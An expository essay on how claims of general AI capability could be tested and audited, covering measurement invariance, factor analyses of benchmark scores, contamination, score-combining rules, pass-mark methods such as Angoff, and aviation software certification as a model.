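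When a language model takes a digit-span test, the digits stay in its context window while it answers, as if a person were reading them from a sheet of paper. Repeating fifty digits is trivial for a model with a long context. A perfect score shows that the model can copy, but gives little reason to expect it to keep track of a complicated argument.

Ilić and Gignac suggest that context window size could serve as a rough proxy for short-term memory. But the developer chooses that size, and it does not show how well the model uses what is in the window. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI.

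### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to two groups of people, such as native speakers and learners of a language. They check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a simple model of one test question:

X = α + λξ + ε

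Here X is the score on the question, ξ is the test-taker's level of the ability, λ is the question's loading on that ability, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of each score, regardless of group. In this model, that requires α, λ and the spread of ε to be the same in both groups.

If λ is 0.6 for people and close to zero for language models, as might happen with digit span, a model's score is almost no evidence of its ability. A difference in α is easier to miss. Suppose language learners score 10 points lower on a reasoning test than native speakers who reason equally well, because the instructions are hard to follow. The test can still rank learners against one another, but a learner who scores 60 reasons as well as a native speaker who scores 70. A definition that requires a machine to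 match an educated adult compares scores between two groups, so both λ and α must be the same for people and machines.

Sühr and colleagues tested one statement from a personality questionnaire, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variation in the answers that the trait accounts for, which is 36% for people but only 6% for GPT-4.

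The comparison is uneven, however, because the human figure measures differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure measures differences between runs of one model. One person who answered the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Treating each model as an individual is also a problem, because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

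### Do abilities go together across models?

Researchers have tested the missing premise by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a subtest, then running the kind of factor analysis that psychologists use on people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt, and Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. Three more analyses appeared in 2026: Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*; a short analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*; and Krakauer's study of change over time, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

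| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor explains 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | The largest of five factors explains 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | The first component explains 90% |

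In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, so the models look more uniform than people do. Ilić and Gignac suggest this is partly because benchmarks contain far more questions than human tests and models don't get tired, which reduces the measurement error that weakens correlations. Another reason they suggest is that their twelve tests cover a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability.

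A strong general factor means only that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others. It does not show that any of them is very capable, since the test scores of a class of six-year-olds would have one too. A definition of general capability therefore cannot use the size of the factor as its pass mark.

The studies also give little support for applying the human list of abilities to machines. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge, four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which also underlies the battery by Hendrycks's group. This arrangement did not fit the data and produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus one combined factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better. The labels may partly explain the poor fit, since the researchers had to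 choose from existing benchmarks and counted a test of commonsense sentence completion as fluid reasoning.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. But they had only 29 models, too few for so many tests, and the factors fit the data poorly.

### Training scale and shared data

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Abilities could similarly correlate across language models because they all increase with training. If scores on two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of training and have nothing else in common, they will still have a correlation of 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8).

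Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, or adjustable values. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the tendency of newer models to score higher, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Size and release date therefore explain some of the common factor, but not most of it.

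The remainder could still come from training, because neither measure captures the amount or quality of a model's training data. Laboratories also train on overlapping collections of internet text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may together measure little more than the computing power used in training.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because it splits up in a model that accounts for size. However, the thesis also reports a version that leaves size out and only converts the scores to a logistic scale. The factor still splits into three in that version, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, so the conversion seems to cause most of the split.

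Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. It explained 92% of the variance in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among the newest ones. The newest group contains only four models with scores on four benchmarks, and random scores for a group that small would give about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to confirm the change.

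Krakauer also finds that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero after the factor is removed. A model above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others, which pushes the average correlation towards −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

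Psychologists also disagree about what causes the general factor in people. Some think it arises because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes. A factor whose cause is disputed can still be useful for prediction, and human test scores do predict school and job performance.

The bigger problem for an audit is that developers can break the correlation. The multiple-choice exam MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that a developer could raise a model's average score by training it on law, but that it would be absurd to say this made the model more generally intelligent. Correlations among past models are a guide to a new model only if its developer trained it in much the same way.

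### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

The main objection to using human tests on machines is that psychologists choose and calibrate the questions for a particular population. The construct, meaning the ability a test is designed to measure, may not apply to machines either. Psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory in people, and nobody has done comparable work for language models.

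Another objection is that many studies had little chance of disproving the claim they tested. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, average human scores often lie near the middle. Some questions are reverse-scored, so a model that always gives the same answer can also score near the middle. "Human-like" averages may therefore reflect only this effect of the scoring.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet also objects that developers know what kinds of task appear in human intelligence tests, so they can work out the solution themselves and build it into a program. The program then passes because its developers were intelligent. Chollet proposes using psychologists' methods for designing tests to create new tests for AI.

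Supporters of human tests can reply that they need the tests only as a checklist. The battery by Hendrycks's group scores ten abilities separately, without assuming that a system that reasons well also has a good memory. It therefore does not need a general factor, which answers part of the objection.

But the same inference is still needed within each ability. A few dozen pattern puzzles stand in for inductive reasoning in general, and a system could solve them well but be bad at noticing patterns in a company's sales figures.

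The checklist is most useful for finding gaps. If a system cannot remember a story it was given the day before, even after testers have tried hard to help it, it lacks something that people have, whichever theory of memory is right. A pass shows that the system can do the tasks on the test, but a claim about the wider ability needs more evidence.

Tests made for machines do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed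 only moderately.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test AI. Contestants cannot use calculators, so the problems are written with numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues start from the tasks instead of the correlations between models. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above", with a written description and example questions for each level.

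A language model applies the descriptions, because the battery's 16,108 questions from 63 tasks need almost 290,000 ratings, which would take too long by hand. Zhou and colleagues report that the model's ratings agree well with people's.

The tester then gives the questions to a system and scores its ability on each scale by how its success changes as the demand on that scale rises. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system only reaches level 2.

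Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. These programs made better predictions than ones based on the text of the questions, including fine-tuned language models. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not seen in training. An auditor needs this kind of prediction because a claim of general capability is mostly about tasks that nobody has tested yet.

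The ratings also showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended. Some have too few questions at certain levels of difficulty, and others require abilities they are not meant to test. Applied to models, the method suggests that a model's knowledge depends largely on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves its logic and mathematics.

A system's ability scores do not depend on which other models took the test, unlike its rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the scales have no human comparison group, so a system's level 4 in logical reasoning cannot be compared with an educated adult's ability until people answer the same questions. The battery consists of text questions, so it also cannot show whether a system can do a week's work or learn a new game.

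The ratings could still be wrong for a machine that solves a task in an unexpected way. For example, long multiplication demands a lot of careful calculation unless the system has a calculator. But unlike the labels on a human test, the ratings lead to predictions that an auditor can check to find where the ratings are wrong.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions, or very similar material, appear in a model's training data. The model may then remember the answer without having the ability that the question is meant to test. Bean and colleagues warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that repeated efforts to raise scores on a popular benchmark have much the same effect, because they produce techniques specific to that benchmark.

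Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them private. Suppose a model answers 90% of 400 public questions correctly but only 84% of 400 new ones. The 6-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But the new questions might be harder. If educated adults score 70% on the public set and 65% on the new one, difficulty could explain most of the gap.

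Models do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which other researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The models kept nearly the same ranking on the new images, but their accuracy changed a lot. Such benchmarks can therefore still help someone choose the best model, but they are less reliable for applying a pass mark of 90%.

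Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A tester can change the names and numbers in a problem or reorder the possible answers without making it harder. If the score falls, the model was relying on details that should not matter. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes greatly affected the results. If the score stays the same, the model probably has not just memorised the wording, but it may have been trained on thousands of similar problems.

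ADeLe's scale for how unusual a question is offers another check. If a model does much worse on more unusual questions with the same other demands, its success on the common ones may come from familiarity.

### Evidence an auditor could demand

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for people who create benchmarks. An auditor could use much of it, along with the methods psychologists use to compare groups, to examine a developer's claim.

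| Evidence | A result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability, including what it leaves out | The tasks cover only a small part of it |
| An analysis of the system's errors | Many failures come from the answer format or confusing instructions |
| Scores on other tests of the same ability and on tests of different ones | A "reasoning" score follows factual knowledge more closely than it follows other reasoning tests |
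| Results for each question, from people and from the system | The system fails questions that people find easy and passes ones they find hard |
| Scores on private and reworded questions | The score falls much more for the system than for people |
| Predictions for new tasks, recorded before the test | The system does much worse than predicted |

An auditor can use question-by-question results to look for a failure of measurement invariance without a large population of models. The auditor runs the system many times and compares the questions it most often gets wrong with the ones people most often get wrong. If the patterns differ, equal total scores may not reflect equal ability, though the difference would not prove that the system lacks the ability.

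Researchers with access to the model can also train it further on the test's format to see how much of the score depended on the format.

Predictions are the most useful evidence for a claim of general capability because they test whether results on the test battery extend to other tasks. Suppose a developer's test results imply that its system will succeed at 80% of planning tasks. An independent group writes 300 new planning tasks, and the system succeeds at 60% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 66%. The developer could still advertise its score on the original tasks, but it should not call that score a measure of planning ability.

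## Choosing the comparison group, the pass mark and the combining rule

Even with a test battery that measures the right abilities, someone has to decide whom to compare the system with, how high it must score and how to combine its scores on different abilities. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether the system has general capability.

### One score, four comparison groups

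In this invented example, 1,000 adults take a reasoning test scored out of 100. Of these adults, 700 finished upper secondary school, and 100 do skilled work that depends on this kind of reasoning.

| Score | All adults | Adults with upper secondary education | Skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 250 | 90 | 0 |
| 40–59 | 400 | 300 | 10 |
| 60–69 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 70–79 | 100 | 92 | 35 |
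| 80–89 | 40 | 38 | 18 |
| 90–100 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **700** | **100** |

A system averages 69.5 over several runs. It outperforms 85% of all adults, 80% of those with secondary education and 40% of skilled workers. The best individual scored 97.

If the pass mark is the median, the system passes when compared with adults with secondary education, the group that Burnell and colleagues propose. It fails when compared with the skilled adults in Google DeepMind's older Levels of AGI, because it would need about 73 points to pass.

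The best individual's score is a poor standard because it depends on how many people take the test. On the usual IQ scale, the best of 100 people would score about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 158. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. At least two experts attempt each task. If two equally good experts try, the better attempt will on average beat about 67% of attempts by similar experts, and with ten experts this rises to 91%. A larger recruiting budget therefore makes the baseline harder to match. Across many tasks, the baseline also combines the best work of different people, so possibly no individual could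 match it. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such composites from their definition, which concerns what one well-educated person can often do.

Similarly, a definition that requires a system to reach the human median on each of ten abilities sets a much higher standard than one that requires it to be as good as the median person overall. Suppose the abilities follow a bell curve and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, roughly as human cognitive tests do. Only one adult in eleven would then be above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

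An auditor needs to know at least who was in the human comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to give the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, developers must also give their field and their education or experience.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population as the comparison group. They rate a question's difficulty as:

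L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is a base estimated separately for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from school studies and other published tests. They then use a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. But this does not show that the model can predict results for populations that none of the tests covered. The method could make benchmarks easier to compare, but a contract should not depend on a language model's estimate of how the world's population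 would score.

### Power means

A combining rule turns separate scores into one result. Many of the common rules belong to a single family, the power means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores, and the exponent p sets how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

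Suppose one system scores 5 out of 10 on each of two abilities, while another scores 10 on one and 0 on the other. Both have an arithmetic mean of 5. Under a generalized mean with exponent p = 0.5, the balanced system still gets 5, but the uneven one gets 2.5. The uneven system's geometric mean is 0.

GPT-5's ten scores on the battery by Hendrycks's group were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. The rules give:

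| Rule | p | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0% |

For p = 0.5, the calculation divides each score by 10, takes the square roots, averages them to get about 0.70, and squares that average. The model's zero for long-term memory storage makes the total zero for every p of 0 or below, whatever its other scores.

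### The coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean hides such weaknesses and that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. Choosing the lowest score instead would make a poor measure of progress, because it stays the same until the weakest ability improves. Fourati therefore averages the power mean over all values of p from −1 to 1:

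C = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati used the earlier profile, in which GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58%. With the corrected scores, the same calculation gives GPT-5 about 23%.

The treatment of zeros matters more than that correction. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from collapsing. As a result, the paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although its text calls it near zero. With true zeros and the corrected scores, the coherence measure would be about 22%. Replacing the zeros with 0.01, a tenth of a point out of 10, would raise it to about 36%.

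Fourati suggests reading the replacement value as the lowest ability the test can detect. But human graders using a ten-point scale can't detect a millionth of the maximum score. Even a value of 0.01 would assume more precision than they have, and using it raises GPT-5's result by more than half.

The measure is also very sensitive to improvements from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the corrected profile, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the coherence score would rise from 23% to 54%. That sensitivity may suit a research team deciding what to work on next. In a contract, three points from a human grader could more than double the result.

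As evidence for the measure, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%, and notes that the model's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how close the scores were without any change in the model.

### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

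Under a compensatory rule, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A conjunctive rule requires the system to reach a separate pass mark for every ability. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie give the example of a test with pass marks of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra passes under a compensatory rule because she has the required total of 56, but fails under a conjunctive rule because her geometry score is too low.

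They favour compensation in many school subjects, since people are not equally good at everything. It makes less sense for a language exam, because reading English very well does not make up for being unable to speak it.

The word "general" supports a conjunctive rule. If a customer hires a general system for a six-month project, excellent mathematics will not make up for forgetting last week's instructions. Chojecki's conjunctive definition of AGI requires a system to meet a threshold in every family of tasks. The system's score in each family is its lowest result across several batteries. This guards against a developer picking the most favourable battery, but it also tends to understate the system's ability, because the lowest result partly reflects bad luck. If a system has the same true score on three batteries and each result has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of the three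 will be about 3.4 points too low on average.

Adding scores together also assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 equally important in both. A conjunctive rule avoids this problem because it compares each score only with its own pass mark.

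The main argument for compensation is reliability. If a system has a true success rate of 75% and attempts 20 tasks for each of ten abilities, each ability score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while the average over all 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3. Zieky and Perie point out that under a conjunctive rule, the least reliable test controls the outcome. One badly designed test of musical judgement could prevent a system from qualifying as generally capable.

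Fourati's criticism of the Hendrycks battery is only partly fair. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% signifies AGI, and an average can reach 100% only if every ability does. Their test for AGI is therefore conjunctive, and strengths can offset weaknesses only in scores below 100%. But someone could easily lower the pass mark to 90%, and a system that scored zero on long-term memory and 100% on everything else would then count as AGI.

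A mixed rule would work better than either extreme. The definition could require a minimum score on each of a few abilities that nothing else can replace, such as remembering instructions and planning, and a high average over the rest. It would have to name the irreplaceable abilities in advance.

### False passes and false failures

Tests only sample a system's performance, so even a good rule will sometimes pass an inadequate system (a false pass) or fail an adequate one (a false failure).

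Suppose the definition requires a true success rate of at least 80%. The auditor draws 100 tasks at random, and the system passes if it gets at least 80 right. A system with a true rate of 75% will pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% will fail about 7% of the time.

| Test | Chance that a 75% system passes | Chance that an 85% system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, at least 80 correct | 15% | 7% |
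| 400 tasks, at least 320 correct | 1% | 0.3% |
| Three tests of 100 tasks, one pass is enough | 38% | 0.03% |
| Two tests of 100 tasks, both must be passed | 2% | 13% |
| 100 tasks, at least 88 correct | 0.1% | 75% |
| 400 tasks, at least 336 correct | Under 0.01% | 26% |

Larger samples reduce both errors, but they help little when a system is very close to the pass mark. A system with a true rate of 79% still passes the 400-task test about a third of the time. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) makes the same point about manufacturing, where the chance of an error depends on the sample size and the true quality of the process as well as the pass mark. A definition should therefore state how much error it tolerates at particular true rates, such as "a system with a true rate of 75% may pass at most 2% of the time".

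Retests can raise or lower the chance of a false pass, depending on the rule for combining their results. If a developer may try three times and keep the best result, that chance rises from 15% to 38%. Pooling all three results lowers it to about 2.5%. Each retest needs new tasks, because repeating the old ones only shows how much the system varies between runs.

The last two rows of the table add a margin by requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 80%. This nearly eliminates false passes, but with 100 tasks, a system that is good enough fails three times out of four. A developer could reasonably ask for a longer test and should probably pay for it.

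These calculations assume that tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks consist of five questions about each of 20 documents, a system that misreads one document may get all five questions wrong. The test then provides less information than 100 independent tasks would, and both errors become more common.

A conjunctive rule, which requires a system to pass every test, raises the chance that a capable system fails. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten ability tests, and the results are independent, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To pass all ten 95% of the time, it would need a 99.5% chance on each. If the chance on each test stayed at 95% but the results were positively correlated, the chance of passing all ten would be above 60%, but never above 95%.

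One fix is to allow one retake, with new tasks, for each ability the system fails. The capable system then passes all ten about 98% of the time. But a system with one real weakness, which had a 15% chance of getting past it by luck, now has a 28% chance.

Another option is to require nine passes out of ten, which raises the capable system's chance of passing to 91%. However, a system with no long-term memory that passes each of the other nine abilities with a probability of 0.95 would also pass 63% of the time. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which analyses such rules for releasing AI models, treats the tests as noisy measurements of one common criterion. It puts requirements that are mandatory in their own right into separate checks, all of which a model must pass. The nine-out-of-ten rule is a poor fit for general capability because the ten tests measure different abilities. It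 suits repeated tests of a single ability much better.

### Setting the rule for each kind of claim

One of the two errors is sometimes obviously worse. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where passing a bad candidate is worse than failing a good one. In most school exams, they say, which error is worse is a matter of values.

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) compares three ways of approving a manufacturing process: a plain threshold, a threshold that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval must reach, and a rule that weighs the harm each error would do. The last is the most flexible. If accepting a false claim would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the auditor should accept the claim only when it is at least 90% likely to be true.

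On the 100-task test with a margin, a claim of attainment requires at least 88 correct answers and a claim of non-attainment requires 71 or fewer. A system with a true rate of 75% is below the threshold, but it would score 71 or less only about 21% of the time. With 400 tasks, it would score low enough to support a claim of non-attainment about two-thirds of the time. Longer tests therefore also help honest developers who want to avoid a duty.

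The combining rule needs to change too. A conjunctive definition protects customers by making attainment hard to claim, but it also lets a developer deny attainment by pointing to one missing ability. If a safety law applied only to systems that pass all ten abilities, GPT-5's zero for memory would have exempted it regardless of its other scores. The developer of a much more dangerous system could stay exempt by leaving out long-term memory. A capable system could also be exempt by chance, since the one in the earlier example fails at least one of the ten abilities 40% of the time.

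A capability threshold that triggers safety duties should let strong abilities offset weak ones, or apply as soon as a system reaches a dangerous level in any one of several abilities. It can also use a less demanding comparison group than an advertisement for "human-level AI" would need. A system could then have to follow the safety rules for general systems before its developer is allowed to call it general.

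### The Angoff method

Examination bodies have been choosing pass marks for decades, often with a method that William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that the borderline candidate should get, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the recommended pass mark. Experts who find probabilities difficult can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly.

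*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. The judges make their estimates, typically see the other judges' estimates, and then estimate again. In the second round, the average estimate ranges from 66.9% for the hardest question to 88.5% for the easiest. The overall average is 73.8%, so a candidate needs eight correct answers out of ten to pass.

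The 13 judges in the example would set pass marks ranging from 63% to 79%, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Ricker, in a review of the method, treats that standard deviation as the standard error of the pass mark. The usual formula for the error of an average divides it by the square root of 13, which gives only 1.3 points. The smaller figure is appropriate for estimating how much the pass mark would change with 13 other judges from the same pool, but it does not cover the possibility that the whole pool is too strict.

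Zieky and Perie say that research supports panels of 10 to 15 judges, and that there is no "true" pass mark for even a perfect panel to discover. The panel only recommends a pass mark, and whoever has the authority to set the standard may adjust it, for example because failing a good candidate would be worse than passing a bad one. The organisers should keep records detailed enough to defend every step later, which would also help an auditor.

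A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education on the method's use in American national school assessments called the method "fundamentally flawed". The report's evidence suggested that judges may be unable to form a stable idea of a borderline candidate. *Angoff anchor statements* adds that the outcome depends on the short description of that candidate, which is often just "minimally acceptable".

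Other methods set the pass mark using real candidates' scores. In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort candidates they know into competent and not yet competent, and then all the candidates take the test. Cizek reports that one reasonable pass mark is the score at which half the candidates were judged competent. In the borderline-group method, the pass mark is the median score of the candidates whom experts judge to be only just competent.

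### Pass marks for AI

No published study appears to have used an Angoff panel to set a pass mark for an AI system. In the closest work, *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) instead used five language models as judges for a medical school exam, alongside ten faculty members. The models' estimates correlated at 0.55 with the questions' actual difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the faculty's estimates, and both sets of judges led to similar pass rates.

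Kassab and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with one another less. That isn't necessarily an advantage, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In a test of general capability, the models would also be setting the pass mark for systems like themselves.

For language models, *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) measures how strongly the people affected want to avoid risk, converts that into a confidence level, and uses statistics to find the matching threshold. This helps with choosing a margin, but it requires examples whose correct classification is already known, and there is no agreed list of which systems are AGI and which are not.

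The same lack of known examples rules out the contrasting-groups method for AI models, but it could still work with people. For the Hendrycks battery, experts could identify adults who are only just "well-educated" by an agreed description and have them take the tests. Their median on the visual reasoning benchmarks could replace the battery's round figure of 80%. An Angoff panel would be more useful for tasks that take weeks, where testing enough people would cost too much.

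Examination bodies often show their judges how real candidates performed, to keep expectations realistic. A panel setting a pass mark for AI should see results from people but not from current AI systems. Otherwise, judges with an interest in the outcome could set the mark just below the best system's score, or just above it.

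## How safety-critical systems are certified

Aviation and other dangerous industries have developed certification procedures in which test results are only part of the evidence. An aviation regulator cannot accept the error rate of an examination board, which lets a few candidates in every hundred pass by luck, and no practical test could show that an airliner's controls fail rarely enough. The standard depends on how much harm a failure would do, and engineers apply it to one function at a time, under stated conditions.

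### One function from proposal to approval

Some airliners have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when the wing is close to stalling, or losing lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. A sensor on the fuselage measures that angle, a computer compares it with a limit, and a motor moves the column. A manufacturer that wanted approval for a new stick pusher would go through roughly these steps:

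1. Intended function: the manufacturer states what the pusher must do, such as push within half a second once the angle passes 15 degrees, and never on the ground.
2. Hazard analysis: engineers list the ways the function could go wrong. The pusher might fail to push, push too weakly, or push during a normal climb just after take-off.
3. Required integrity: the harm from each failure determines how rare it must be and how strict the development process has to be.
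4. Requirements: engineers turn the function and the hazards into detailed rules, for example that the computer must ignore the sensors if they differ by more than 3 degrees.
5. Tests: at least one test checks each requirement, and the records link the requirement to the code and the result.
6. Independent review: people who did not do the work check the analysis, the code and the tests.
7. Approval: the regulator, or someone acting for it, accepts that the evidence shows compliance.
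8. Re-approval after a change: the manufacturer works out which earlier conclusions still hold and repeats the rest of the work.

The hazard analysis affects every later step. In the United States, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes by their effects. The table adds the usual numerical limits and the software level for each class.

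| Class of failure | Effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million | B |
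| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of route | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | – | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | – | E |

An unwanted push just after take-off could send the aircraft into the ground, so it would count as catastrophic. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives the same limit of one in a billion for Europe.

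Regulators derived that limit from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one at most once per billion hours. The 100 was an arbitrary round number, so the limit is only partly based on accident data.

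Under the FAA's fail-safe concept, designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A pusher that can crash the aircraft because of one bad sensor doesn't meet this requirement, even if that model of sensor has never broken. To meet it, the designers could add a second sensor, limit the motor's force so that the pilots can pull against it, and install a warning light and a cut-off switch. If they can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one, so adding a second sensor doesn't help if both would freeze in the same icy cloud.

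### Software levels in DO-178C

Engineers can estimate how often a motor will wear out from the records of similar motors. Software instead fails whenever particular circumstances trigger an error in it, and nobody knows in advance how often those circumstances will occur. Aviation regulators therefore require a stricter development process for software whose failure could do more harm.

The usual process for certifying airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the law. A manufacturer may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow the standard in all applicable respects.

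DO-178C lists objectives for each level, such as checking that the requirements are consistent or that the code matches the design. Some objectives require independence, so someone other than the author has to do the check.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself |
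| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | 26 | 2 | No rule |
| E | 0 | 0 | No rule |

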